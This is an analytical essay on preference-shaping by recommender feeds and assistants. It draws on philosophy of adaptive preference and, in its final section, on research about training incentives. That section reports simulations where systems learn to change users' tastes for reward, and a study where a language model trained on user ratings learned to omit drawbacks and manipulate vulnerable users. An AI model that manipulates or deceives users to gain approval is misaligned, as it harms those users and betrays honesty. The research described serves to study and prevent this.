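In Happy Parent, the person values a child-free life at 12 and a life as a parent at 8. If she adopts, she will value being a parent at 128. Suppose that she now gives her present self three quarters of the weight and her future self one quarter. Adopting scores

¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38.

If she stays child-free, her values do not change, so that outcome scores 12 whatever the weights. In Unhappy Parent, she values a child-free life at 120 and being a parent at 128, but once she adopts she will value being a parent at only 12. Adopting scores

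¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99,

which is less than 120. The repaired test therefore rules out the nudge in Unhappy Parent.

Pettigrew's local utilities measure how someone values a whole history of the world, and Ana's numbers cover only an evening. But we can apply the same method if we imagine that she values a life of such evenings in the same proportions, and keep the assumption of a common scale. If the feed leaves her alone, she values her articles at 7 throughout, so that life scores 7. Before the retraining, with the same weights, it scores

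¾ × 3 + ¼ × 9 = 4.5.

Afterwards, if she gives three quarters of the weight to the self she then is, it scores

¼ × 3 + ¾ × 9 = 7.5.

| | The change, scored beforehand | The change, scored afterwards with the weights reversed | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | 38 | 98 | 12 |
| Unhappy Parent | 99 | 41 | 120 |
| Ana | 4.5 | 7.5 | 7 |

Retraining Ana fails the test, which requires approval at both times. If *w* is the later self's share of the weight, retraining scores 3(1 − *w*) + 9*w*, which is more than 7 only if *w* is more than two thirds. To approve beforehand, the reader would have to give the viewer's opinion more than twice the weight of her own. The prospective adopter in Happy Parent needs to give her later self only a little over one thirtieth of the weight.

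When a system reliably pleases the people it changes, only the earlier self is likely to object. The feed's effect on Ana's later opinion therefore isn't enough to justify it, which improves on Thaler and Sunstein's version. But strong enough later approval can still outweigh the earlier self's objection. If the feed had made Ana love clips at 20 instead of 9, retraining her would have scored 7.25 beforehand and passed. As with the threshold that St. Jules rejects, a company could defend itself by changing its users more thoroughly. A similar problem arises in Happy Parent, which Pettigrew first offers as a nudge that seems illegitimate. The repaired test then permits it because the parent's later enthusiasm is so great.

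The student's course has the same numbers as the feed, so it also fails with these weights. Anyone who approves of the course has to argue that the student's weights should be different.

### Who sets the weights

Pettigrew argues that a person decides for herself, within limits, how much weight to give her past, present and future selves. She owes each self at least some weight, unless she finds its values morally abhorrent. She may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for her, or to future selves who will bear most of the effects of her choice. Beyond that, she can favour the selves in whom she recognises herself, or weigh them all as equally as possible.

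Suppose that each year of Ana's life counts equally, and that her tastes would otherwise be stable from the age of ten until she dies at eighty. Retraining passes if more than two thirds of those seventy years come after it, which means it must happen before she is about thirty-three. For a fifteen-year-old it scores about 8.6 against 7. Equal weighting therefore supports the literature course, since school pupils have most of their lives ahead of them, but it supports a company that teaches teenagers to prefer clips just as much.

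Anyone applying the test also has to find out what weights a person uses. Pettigrew suggests looking at what she says, what she has chosen in the past, and what people in general say and choose. Someone who says she cannot recognise herself in the parent she would become probably gives that parent little weight. Companies have plenty of records of their users' choices, but Ana's taps are hard to interpret even as evidence of what she likes this evening, let alone of how much she cares about her future selves.

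Often she has not set her weights, because she has never thought about the matter. Pettigrew thinks a nudge may still be legitimate if there is strong evidence that she would have set them in a way that favoured it. He objects to nudges that set them in a way she would not have chosen, because a government that shapes its citizens' ends abuses its power, as it would by ordering party propaganda in schools. He does not object on grounds of autonomy, since on one common account people are autonomous if they endorse their ends on reflection, and she would endorse hers afterwards. He suggests that his objection may apply to any actor with very significant power over someone's life. A large platform might qualify, though people can leave a platform more easily than a country.

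A system might also influence the weights a user gives her present and later selves. Suppose that before Ana's tastes begin to change, an assistant persuades her that clinging to her present self is narrow-minded and that she should side with the person she could become. If her later self's share rises from 0.25 to 0.7, retraining scores 7.2 beforehand and passes at both times. The assistant has then obtained her approval through the kind of influence the test was meant to check. We could require the test to use the weights she would have had without the assistant, but we would again have to decide what would have happened without it.

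Pettigrew (2021) makes a similar point in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* about meta-preferences, the preferences people have about their own preferences. Meta-preferences often change along with the preferences they are about, so anyone who uses them to judge whether a change was good for someone has to choose which meta-preferences to consult.

The result can also depend on when somebody first applies the test. Suppose Ana is halfway through the change and values clips at 6 and articles at 5.5. If the feed stopped changing her preferences there, she would go on watching clips at 6. With the original weights, completing the change scores 6.75 beforehand and 8.25 afterwards, so it passes. The company is therefore permitted to finish retraining her, even though it was not permitted to start. To prevent this, the test has to cover the whole process from the start, but people may not notice when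 a gradual change began.

### Present or later preferences

Weighting Ana's old and new preferences is a compromise between judging her by the old ones and judging her by the new ones. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve argues that such compromises share the faults of both approaches. He distinguishes a person's limited preferences, which rank situations with her tastes held fixed, from her extended preferences, which also rank the tastes she might have.

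In Voorhoeve's example, a struggling artist rates his present life at 0.8, on a scale where 0 is the worst life he can imagine for himself and 1 is the best. He rates the life of a successful banker, with a banker's tastes, at 0.3. If he became that banker, he would rate that life at 1. If we judge each life by the extended preferences he would have while living it, becoming a banker would improve his life from 0.8 to 1, but this ignores his present interest in what sort of person he becomes. If we judge both lives by his present extended preferences, the change would make his life worse, from 0.8 to 0.3, but once he was a contented banker we would be judging his life by values he no longer held.

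The second option is awkward for anyone who says the feed harmed Ana because clips are worth only 3 by her old preferences. If a rival company later turned her back into a reader against her wishes, her evenings would improve from 3 to 7 by those same preferences, so the rival would have benefited her. Yet many people who object to the first retraining would object to the second for the same reason.

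Voorhoeve considers averaging a person's extended preferences according to how long he holds them. On this view, if the artist spent thirty years with an artist's values and then ten with a banker's, evening classes in art appreciation would improve his welfare even though he now saw no value in them. Pettigrew could reply that his weights do not measure welfare, but are for deciding how to choose on behalf of all one's selves and when others may steer someone. That seems right, but then Ana's 4.5 and 7.5 are not amounts of welfare. Failing the test suggests that the company should not have retrained her, but does not show that the retraining left her worse off.

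The dilemma arises only if a person's extended preferences change. Voorhoeve describes a hedonist who plans to have her birthday dinner at a fish restaurant and then comes to prefer steak. Steak is clearly the better dinner for her, because she has always wanted whatever she would enjoy most. If Ana felt the same way about her evenings, Ana the reader and Ana the viewer would agree that 9 is better than 7. Her later approval would be trustworthy because she would have shared it as a reader.

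Voorhoeve also allows that a later judgment may not count if the change came from coercion, oppression, an unduly limiting environment or interference with a person's ability to think. A feed that hid articles until Ana forgot about them might be an unduly limiting environment. A feed that kept articles easy to find but ranked clips above them is harder to describe that way.

For public questions of justice, Voorhoeve proposes measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, instead of by preference satisfaction. These goods include health, leisure, developing one's capacities, and conditions that help people keep or develop the tastes they want to have. By that measure, the feed would have left Ana worse off if it made it harder for her to remain a reader when she wanted to, or to become one again if she changed her mind. Critics object that a single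 list for everyone cannot fully respect each person's own view of her good. Voorhoeve replies that no preference-based measure can do so either if people can change their minds about which preferences to have.

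## Field cases and theories of adaptive preference

In one of Aesop's fables, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form in response to limited options, as when someone stops wanting what she cannot have. Development economists took up the idea because people who are poor or oppressed often say they are content. Taken at face value, their answers would suggest that nobody owes them anything more. Ana's 9 raises a similar doubt, but in some of the field cases researchers could check the answers against other evidence.

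### Reports of contentment

In a 1944 survey in India after the Bengal famine, only 2.5% of widows called their health ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5% of widowers, although the widows suffered more from malnutrition and related illnesses. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) recounts how the economist Amartya Sen used these figures to argue against theories that measure welfare by preferences. A government that spent its health budget on the least satisfied people would have treated the widowers first.

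The figures show that satisfaction with one's health is a poor guide to one's health, but they don't show what the widows preferred. A woman underfed since childhood may not know what good health feels like, in which case she lacks knowledge and her preferences may be ordinary. She may also think it improper to complain. Begon adds a possibility suggested by the philosopher Serene Khader, that the widow may have given her food to her children because she cared more about them than about herself, or because well-fed children could look after her later. Her preference would then be a sensible response to a terrible situation.

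Like Sen, Martha Nussbaum thinks governments should not rely on such reports. She describes Jayamma, a labourer in Trivandrum, in southern India, who for decades carried bricks on her head at a kiln that paid women less than men and never promoted them to more skilled jobs. Nussbaum reports that Jayamma did not protest or even seem angry, because she regarded this as the way things were.

But not protesting is different from preferring lower pay. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that critics who cite such cases rely on a questionable concept of preference. Baber thinks that if welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, we can easily explain why poor women are badly off. Jayamma may have kept quiet because complaining would have achieved nothing, and she might gladly have taken equal wages if offered them. A preference theorist could then say that she was badly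 off because she was not getting what she preferred.

This defence doesn't help Ana, because she could read an article any evening and chooses clips instead. Her case also lacks anything like the evidence of malnutrition that contradicted the widows' answers. A test of her concentration or a record of what she learns in a year might provide such evidence, but her satisfaction cannot.

In *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, Marsh (2019) usefully distinguishes a person's report that she is happy from her report that she would have been no better off otherwise. His example is Anita, a deaf woman who says that she is happy and values being deaf. Her experience is excellent evidence for both, but weaker evidence that she would have been no better off as a hearing person, because she has never been one. Marsh likewise feels sure that he would have been less happy as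 a lawyer in Australia than he is as a philosopher in Minnesota, but he doubts that he knows it.

Ana is in a better position to judge than Anita, because she was a reader only a year ago. Marsh accepts that someone who had lost her hearing and still thought deafness was no worse than hearing would have a much stronger claim to be believed. But Ana remembers last year's reading, not the evenings she would be having now if the feed hadn't shaped her preferences.

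### Faults in how a preference formed

Elster thinks the fox's new preference is irrational because it came from a process the fox is unaware of. If the fox had noticed that the grapes were too high and deliberately cultivated a taste for fruit on lower branches, Elster would have called this character planning and not objected. He also distinguishes adaptation from learning. Someone who has learned from experience that she dislikes grapes will still dislike them when they come within reach, whereas the fox would presumably want them again if the branch dropped.

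Unlike the fox's grapes, Ana's articles never went out of reach. She had no disappointment to soothe, yet her rating of articles still fell from 7 to 4. Elster distinguishes sour grapes, where the fox changes his own preferences, from manipulation, where somebody else changes them. The feed looks closer to manipulation, even if nobody at the company intended the result.

Ana, like the fox, did not notice the change, but people often adapt without noticing, and often for the better. Nussbaum's example is the child who dreams of being the best opera singer or basketball player and grows into an adult with more modest plans. Nobody distrusts the adult's choice of career because the dream faded by itself. Elizabeth Barnes likewise objects that few of our preferences would meet Elster's standard of rationality, and Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences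 philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. The student, too, may have come to love articles without noticing.

Because Ana didn't notice the change, she has some reason to say that she was not in charge of it, but that does not show that her evenings are worse. The fox is worse off because he is missing something he would enjoy, and Begon turns this into a test. A preference is "well-being adaptive" if it was irrationally formed and the person would be better off giving it up and getting what she then wanted instead. The fox would be better off wanting the grapes and reaching them. If Ana went back to wanting articles and read them, her satisfaction with her evenings would fall from 9 to 7, so by that measure her preference is not well-being adaptive. Only a theory on which articles are good for her in some way beyond satisfaction could give a different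 result.

### Faults in what a preference is for

Nussbaum thinks Elster is wrong about what makes adaptive preferences a problem. She and Sen developed the capability approach, which holds that justice requires people to have certain real opportunities. Her list of central capabilities includes bodily health, practical reason and emotional attachments. In her view, a change in preferences is a problem only if it leads people to prefer things they should not.

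Nussbaum illustrates this with educational videos made by SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women, which encourage women to be more aware of their options. Most people would say the videos improve their viewers' preferences. But nobody would call it progress if the videos taught women to hide indoors all day. Nussbaum concludes that we approve of the videos because we already think self-respect and economic independence are good. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, she acknowledges that her list includes things that many women have not wanted for themselves.

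Begon points out that this may be circular. The list is supposed to rest on agreement among people whose preferences are reliable, but if people count as reliable only when they value what is on the list, their agreement proves little. Begon instead requires that people have had an opportunity before their rejection of it counts. If a man joins a religious order after a comfortable life, his rejection of material comfort is evidence of how much it matters, but the same rejection from a woman who has never been allowed any comfort is not.

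By this rule, Ana's opinion of reading counts because she knows what it is like. If a teenager who has had a feed since childhood and never finished a long article said he didn't miss reading, that would be poor evidence about whether other people need the opportunity to read.

Nussbaum's own account doesn't clearly imply that there is anything wrong with Ana's clips either. Nussbaum's list protects what people are able to do, and leaves them free not to do it. Just as someone with plenty of food may fast, someone who can read may watch clips instead. The feed would take an ability from Ana only if it left her unable to follow a long article, and we can't tell from her ratings whether it has.

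In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader also judges preferences by their content, but adds two conditions. On her definition, an adaptive preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that do not favour flourishing, and is one we believe the person might be persuaded to change if she examined it and her conditions improved. She rejects Elster's view that such preferences must be irrational or unconscious, so a malnourished widow who knows exactly why she gives her food away can still have one.

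Ana's case depends mostly on the first condition. An evening of clips is consistent with basic flourishing, but years of evenings without sleep or friends might not be. The other conditions involve facts that someone could investigate, such as whether users go back to their old habits after a few weeks with a different feed. However, many people would give up even a harmless taste after thinking about it and trying something else, so a change of mind would not by itself show that the old taste was bad for them.

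### Does adaptation matter?

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2018) argues that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, something other than their being adaptive must explain why. He takes no position on whether they are problematic.

One can see the force of this by imagining a second labourer at Jayamma's kiln who has the same wages and is just as indifferent to them, but who was born with few material desires and would have been indifferent even if she had grown up rich. If low pay is bad for Jayamma because it leaves her hungry or because it is unfair, it is bad for the second woman for the same reason. How Jayamma became indifferent seems to add nothing to either complaint.

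*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) answers Dorsey with a psychological account of what goes wrong in such preferences, returning to something like Elster's view. A simpler reason to care about a preference's history is that adaptation can make a person's report of their situation less reliable, even if adaptation is not what makes the situation bad. The widows' answers were misleading because the women had grown used to poor health. Sen needed only this claim about evidence, and Dorsey's argument about explanation does not challenge it.

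Dorsey's argument implies that "the feed changed Ana's tastes" is not a complete complaint. Whoever makes it must add that the feed damaged her concentration, deceived her, or took away something that was good for her.

### Good looking back, bad looking forward

Most of these accounts assume that a preference is either good or bad for the person who has it. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same preference can be both, depending on when we assess it. Some experiences change people so much that what they want afterwards is better for them, as they now are, than the alternatives. Yet before the change, a different experience might have been better for them. Terlazzo thinks this is true on all of the most widely defended theories of well-being.

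Suppose Ana had been about to join a reading group that would have raised her enjoyment of articles to 11, and the feed shaped her preferences first. Clips are now better for her than articles, by 9 to 4, so taking them away would only make her evenings worse. But when the feed began, joining the reading group would have been better for her than the feed, by 11 to 9. Terlazzo's view explains why someone might object both to building the feed and to confiscating Ana's phone.

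Without the reading group, the forward-looking objection again depends on whether we judge outcomes by Ana's satisfaction or by her original values. We can use Terlazzo's distinction to decide when to compare her options, but not which values to judge them by. Because the distinction concerns transformative experiences, it also seems better suited to a companion app that remakes someone's whole life than to a change in evening entertainment.

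### Is the diagnosis insulting?

Barnes argues that philosophers are too ready to dismiss what disabled people say about their own lives. *Precis of The Minority Body* summarises her view that a physical disability does not by itself make someone's life better or worse, though it may often involve some harm. Many disabled people say they value being disabled, and critics reply that they have merely adapted. Barnes thinks this reply is mostly unjustified and is an instance of testimonial injustice, Miranda Fricker's term for giving people's word less credit than it deserves because of prejudice.

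Barnes also argues that the reply would prove too much, because one could equally tell a happy gay man that he had only adapted to a sad situation. People once said similar things with great confidence. She proposes distrusting preferences that come from outside influences, especially social wrongs, and trusting those that come from facts about who a person is. On this view, we should distrust the kidnap victim's love for her captor but trust the value a person places on her sexuality or her deafness.

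Begon doubts that the line is in the right place. Much of what makes deafness disabling comes from a society designed for hearing people, while chronic pain would remain disabling in any society. Begon prefers to ask whether someone has had the central capabilities. A deaf person with a good education and people to sign with has them, so her preferences count like anyone else's.

Begon offers a less insulting explanation of why some preferences do not count. A preference is "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to, even if it is rational. The widow who feeds her children first has judged her interests well, but her contentment is no reason to spend less on her health or that of other widows. The fox has misjudged his interests, but he is not entitled to the grapes. A kidnap victim who no longer wants to leave has a preference that is a poor guide to both interests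 and entitlements. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, adds that all adaptive preferences are nonautonomous, but only those that mislead people about their own interests are irrational.

Marsh partly agrees with Barnes. Marsh thinks Barnes's argument gives us good reason to believe people who say they value being disabled, but gives less support to the claim that disabled people in general are no worse off, because their testimony is mixed. Marsh quotes people who call their conditions bad in themselves, and cites a study in which 58% of participants with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, did not want to be resuscitated if their hearts stopped. A critic who quotes only contented people also ignores some disabled people's testimony.

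Telling Ana that she has been duped into liking clips could be insulting too. She does not belong to a group whose word people habitually discount, so the charge of testimonial injustice is weaker. But critics of popular entertainment have often been wrong. Eighteenth-century moralists worried that novels were harming young women, and teachers now assign those novels. Begon's distinction lets someone defend Ana's access to articles without telling her that she is wrong about how she likes to spend her evenings.

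Relying on a list of central capabilities has a weakness, because Begon says that the list changes with what people can reasonably expect. A sixteenth-century villager and a twentieth-century widow might have been equally hungry and content, but only the widow was entitled to better, because better health care had become possible. Expectations can presumably fall as well as rise. If nearly everyone lost the ability to follow a long argument, a later generation might leave it off the list. Defaults based on common practice have the same problem.

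### From the kiln to the feed

Jayamma adjusted to bad options, whereas Ana's options are at least as good as before, since the feed added clips without removing articles. Ana's choice is therefore harder to treat as resignation.

Another difference is that the kiln's rules were the same for every woman who worked there, while a feed adjusts to each user separately. The women could compare their wages with the men's, and an organiser could address them all at once, as SEWA did with its videos. Ana has never seen her sister's feed, so she cannot easily tell whether it would have left her tastes alone. She also cannot always find out why her own feed shows her what it does. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, notes that recommenders form their own categories from patterns in the data, and that their engineers seldom know what those categories are.

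The company also gains from the change in Ana, much as the owner of a kiln gains when his workers don't ask for more. The difference is that the owner doesn't have to make his workers resigned, because poverty and custom already do. The feed influences Ana through the same learning from her taps that earns the company money. This is a good reason to check whether the new taste serves her as well as it serves the company, although profit alone doesn't prove that the feed harms her, just as it doesn't prove that novelists harm their readers.

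Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, offers a test that covers these features better than the fable does. She calls a change in someone's values illegitimate if the person could not determine the change herself and correct its course, or if something significantly impeded her in doing so. Under this test, what matters is whether Ana could have seen where the feed was taking her and turned back, regardless of whether her new values are good or her old options remain open.

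Ammann's test can separate the feed from the literature course. A student can read the syllabus in advance, argue with the teacher, and go back to clips when the course ends. Ana had no warning that the feed would change her tastes, and it is hard to resist a gradual change that nobody has told you about. But a compulsory course with a domineering teacher might fail the test, and a feed that showed Ana how her tastes were changing and let her reset them might pass.

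Ammann also worries that a system that has to predict what people want will tend to make them simpler. An assistant would guess someone's dinner correctly more often if she always wanted a burger and fries. This tendency is not inevitable, since a feed optimized for the next click might make people less predictable. But if it does occur, the user could also complain that her life has become narrower, even if she had agreed to the change.

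### Authenticity and autonomy

Critics often say that recommenders make people less authentic or less autonomous. Brown's account of authenticity has two parts. The first comes from Harry Frankfurt, who held that people are true to themselves when they act on desires they endorse on reflection. Brown calls the endorsing attitudes second-order desires, which are a kind of meta-preference. The second part is self-understanding.

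Recommenders do badly on endorsement, in Brown's view, because they learn mainly from behaviour, which is as hard to interpret as Ana's viewing log. If someone stops at a video for twelve seconds, the system records the same thing whether he enjoyed it or was talking to his spouse. A simplified scoring formula that Brown reproduces shows what happens next:

Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

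P is the estimated probability of each outcome. The negative terms penalise some kinds of poor content, but no term measures whether the user wants to be someone who watches this sort of video.

Brown's criticism applies to Ana if she wishes she still read in the evenings. She may rank clips first every night and disapprove of that ranking, in which case the feed keeps serving a desire she would rather not have. But if the feed has also changed her second-order desires so that she endorses her love of clips, the criticism hardly applies, because it depends on users being in conflict with their own desires.

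Brown also thinks that recommenders can help people understand themselves. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist described as "sapphic". The recommendations led her to question her sexuality, but she reached the conclusion herself.

Such inferences can go wrong. In one of Brown's invented cases, Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees a lot of content aimed at conservative Muslim women and concludes that she must be behaving like one. She starts avoiding her conservative relatives. But the system may have chosen the content because of her neighbourhood. Brown concludes that recommendations need to come with explanations if people are to learn from them.

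Explanations would not be enough for Ana. Her feed could include a true explanation that it recommends clips because she behaves like other people who love them. That would be accurate about her present tastes, but she might conclude that she had always had them, when the feed had helped to create them.

Philosophers also disagree about what autonomy requires, as Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) discuss in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. On "internalist" theories, people are autonomous if they act on motives they recognise as their own. Ana does, so she is autonomous. On "externalist" theories, people also need to respond to good reasons, and some histories of manipulation disqualify them. Externalist theories can explain what is wrong with Ana's history, but their defenders have trouble finding a non-arbitrary way to say which influences disqualify someone. Every self is open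 to influence, as Bonicalzi and colleagues stress, so Ana cannot be disqualified merely because she did not invent her tastes.

They also distinguish being autonomous from having a right that others treat you as autonomous. If a company designs an advertisement to trick visitors to its website and they see through it, their autonomy is intact, but the company has still treated them as something to exploit. A company could violate Ana's right in this way even if her love of clips is entirely her own. The same is true of other rights that might ground a complaint that she was wronged but not harmed.

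### Harm, autonomy or justice

These diagnoses show that Ana's evenings are worse for her only if they include a claim about what is good for her. Khader's includes one explicitly, so it can support a charge of harm if the clips crowd out something a person needs. Nussbaum's supports a charge of injustice if Ana has lost a central capability, and also a charge of harm if having that capability is part of living well. Elster's and Ammann's are about how a preference changed, which doesn't establish harm, because a change that a person didn't control can still turn out well for her.

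| Diagnosis | What it implies about Ana | Complaint it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Elster: an unnoticed process formed the preference | She did not notice, but nothing she wanted was out of reach | Lack of autonomy |
| Nussbaum: the preference is for the wrong thing | No fault while she can still read if she chooses | Injustice; also harm if the capability is part of welfare |
| Khader: the preference conflicts with basic flourishing | No fault shown, unless clips cost her something like sleep or friendship | Harm |
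| Begon: the preference misleads about interests or about entitlements | Not misleading about her interests if satisfaction measures them; her view of reading counts because she has tried it | Harm in the first case, injustice in the second |
| Dorsey: adaptation explains nothing | The change in her tastes is not itself a fault | None without a further reason |
| Terlazzo: the verdict depends on when we ask | Clips are good for her now; the feed may have been a bad prospect beforehand | Harm, but only looking forward |
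| Ammann: she could not steer or reverse the change | Depends on what she could see and undo | Lack of autonomy |
| Brown: the system serves desires she does not endorse | No fault if she endorses her love of clips | Lack of authenticity |
| Bonicalzi and colleagues: the company does not treat her as autonomous | Depends on the company's methods | Violation of a right |

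## Mathematical models and simulations of preference shaping

A feed can teach Ana to love clips even if the company that runs it doesn't want her to. If engineers train the feed to keep her engaged over many evenings, it can score higher by changing her tastes than by serving the ones she already has. Computer scientists have worked out when this happens and have proposed training objectives meant to prevent it. Anyone who writes such an objective has to decide whether Ana's old preferences or her new ones count, and can't leave the question open, because training requires a numerical score.

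### Why changing a user can pay

Suppose the feed's score for an evening is the value Ana places on it at the time, and that one evening with only clips on offer is enough to change her preferences. On the first evening, the feed shows her clips while she still values them at 3, so it scores 4 less than the 7 it would have scored with articles. From then on she values clips at 9, and by showing them the feed scores 2 more each evening than it would have if it had left her preferences alone.

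Over two evenings, retraining her scores 3 + 9 = 12 and articles score 14. Over three evenings, both total 21. Over four, retraining scores 30 and articles score 28. More generally, if retraining takes *k* evenings, it gives a higher total whenever the engineers score the feed over more than 3*k* evenings. A feed that needs a month to change Ana's tastes gets a higher total by changing them if its score covers more than three months.

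Engineers can train a feed on long-run scores with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns to repeat those that led to higher total reward. The software only has to find that long runs of clips early on tend to come before high scores, which it can do without any concept of Ana's tastes.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for this kind of incentive. The test uses a diagram with arrows from the system's decision to the things it affects, and from those things to its reward. The system has an "instrumental control incentive" over one of those things, such as the user's opinions, if the decision would still matter to the reward when it worked only through that thing. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the thing in question, to the reward. In Ana's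 case the path runs from posts to tastes to clicks. The diagram cannot show how strong the incentive is, because that depends on numbers like hers.

A system can also have an incentive and never act on it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, list reasons such as limited data, too little training, or settling on a strategy that is good but not the best. A feed's algorithm might never find that showing a month of clips increases its reward. Simulations can show whether a particular learning method finds such strategies. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) applies the diagram test to media recommendation. In its simulation, summarised in the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a standard algorithm learned to polarise users with its early recommendations and then succeeded more consistently by catering to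 their polarised tastes.

### Approval as the reward

An assistant trained on user approval can, like Ana's feed, influence users first and be rewarded later. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In some conversations the user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

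Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic because it makes the harmful choice pleasant for everyone, so they also tested therapy-style conversations in which only some users rewarded bad advice. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from cues about their background. It encouraged their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible answers. Filtering out bad conversations during training with another language model helped in some settings, but in others the model being trained learned subtler manipulation.

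These experiments show that assistants trained on approval can learn to raise their ratings in ways the developers never intended. They don't show that such training changes what people want, because the assistants mostly exploited weaknesses the users already had, and the users were language models.

### Forecasting shifts before release

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed that companies forecast how a new recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. The method starts from records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from her history. A formula, which the researchers have to assume in advance, then predicts her choice from those preferences and the next list of items. Training adjusts the network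 until the predicted choices match the real ones. The network can then simulate the user. The new recommender offers a list, the network picks an item, the pick is added to the history, and the process repeats.

That predicts how her preferences would change, but does not establish whether she should mind. Carroll and colleagues penalised recommenders for moving users far from "safe shifts", which were changes the researchers were willing to trust. They did not try to define a good change. Their reference points were the user's initial preferences and her "natural" shift, which they defined as the change she would undergo if a recommender showed her items at random. For each item the user chooses, the penalised objective adds together its values under her current, initial and "natural" preferences.

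They tested this on simulated users whose tastes were represented as directions on a circle. All started near the same direction. Users whose tastes moved towards either of two other directions became more predictable, and so gave the recommender more engagement. The users also shifted their tastes towards what they expected the recommender to offer, a rule adapted from an economic theory of how people choose convenient preferences.

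| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender without a penalty steered users into one region and got the most engagement. But the users' eventual choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty prevented most of this and reduced engagement by about 30%.

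The simulation shows that the incentive can exist and that a system trained by a standard method will act on it. But Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which this would happen. Because they also wrote the rule by which the simulated users changed, only studies of real people can provide evidence that people change this way.

In a second test, the recommenders trained on the network's imitation of users instead of on the simulated users themselves. The network forecast that the unpenalised recommender would score 7.17 on the three values combined, more than double its true score of 3.36. For the penalised one, the forecast of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52. The forecasts ranked the two correctly, but the large overestimate should worry anyone who wants to use the method, because the unpenalised recommender is the one a company would most need to catch.

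### How natural is a random feed?

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find the reasoning behind safe shifts promising but think "the execution is lacking", because the "natural" shift is only how a user's preferences change under random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues had offered this shift as a stand-in for an ideal they could not measure, in which the user can access and take in all content.

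A random feed is a poor stand-in for that ideal because its contents depend on the catalogue. If nine in ten items are clips, random recommendations are mostly clips, and a company can change what counts as natural by buying more clips.

The result for Ana can reverse depending on how a random feed would affect her tastes. If it would leave them unchanged, an evening of articles scores 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 on the penalised objective and an evening of clips after retraining scores 9 + 3 + 3 = 15, so the system leaves her alone. But if the catalogue is mostly clips, and a random feed would leave her valuing clips at 8 and articles at 4, leaving her alone scores 7 + 7 + 4 = 18 and retraining her scores 9 + 3 + 8 = 20. The objective now favours retraining her, even though Ana and the feed under test are the same as before.

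### Eight objectives for changing preferences

Engineers usually model reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. Their version adds a set Θ of "cognitive states" that the person might be in, and gives each one, θ, its own reward function *R*_θ. The transition rule becomes

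T(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*),

the probability that action *a*, taken in state *s* with a person in cognitive state θ, leads to state *s′* and cognitive state θ′. The system's actions can now change how the person scores those very actions.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would currently score this at −100, but if the system turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he would score further exposure at +100. No course of action is best under both of Bob's reward functions, so Carroll and colleagues call the case "normatively ambiguous". Ana's case is ambiguous in the same way. Training a system in such cases still requires choosing an objective, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight.

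| Objective | What it maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each moment's value by the preferences held at that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The value of everything by the preferences held at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The value of everything by the preferences held at the start | Locks those preferences in |
| Natural shifts | Value by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that course |
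| Constrained real-time | Real-time value, but only if her preferences develop as they would have without the system | Rules out teaching, and often everything except inaction |
| Myopic | Value at the next step only | Makes systems less capable, and some influence pays at once |
| Privileged | Value by one set of preferences that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Value for every set of preferences she could come to have, with none worse off than under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

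Three of these objectives give clear results for Ana over a hundred evenings, assuming again that one evening is enough to retrain her. If the feed does not retrain her, she reads articles every evening and scores 700 on each of the three.

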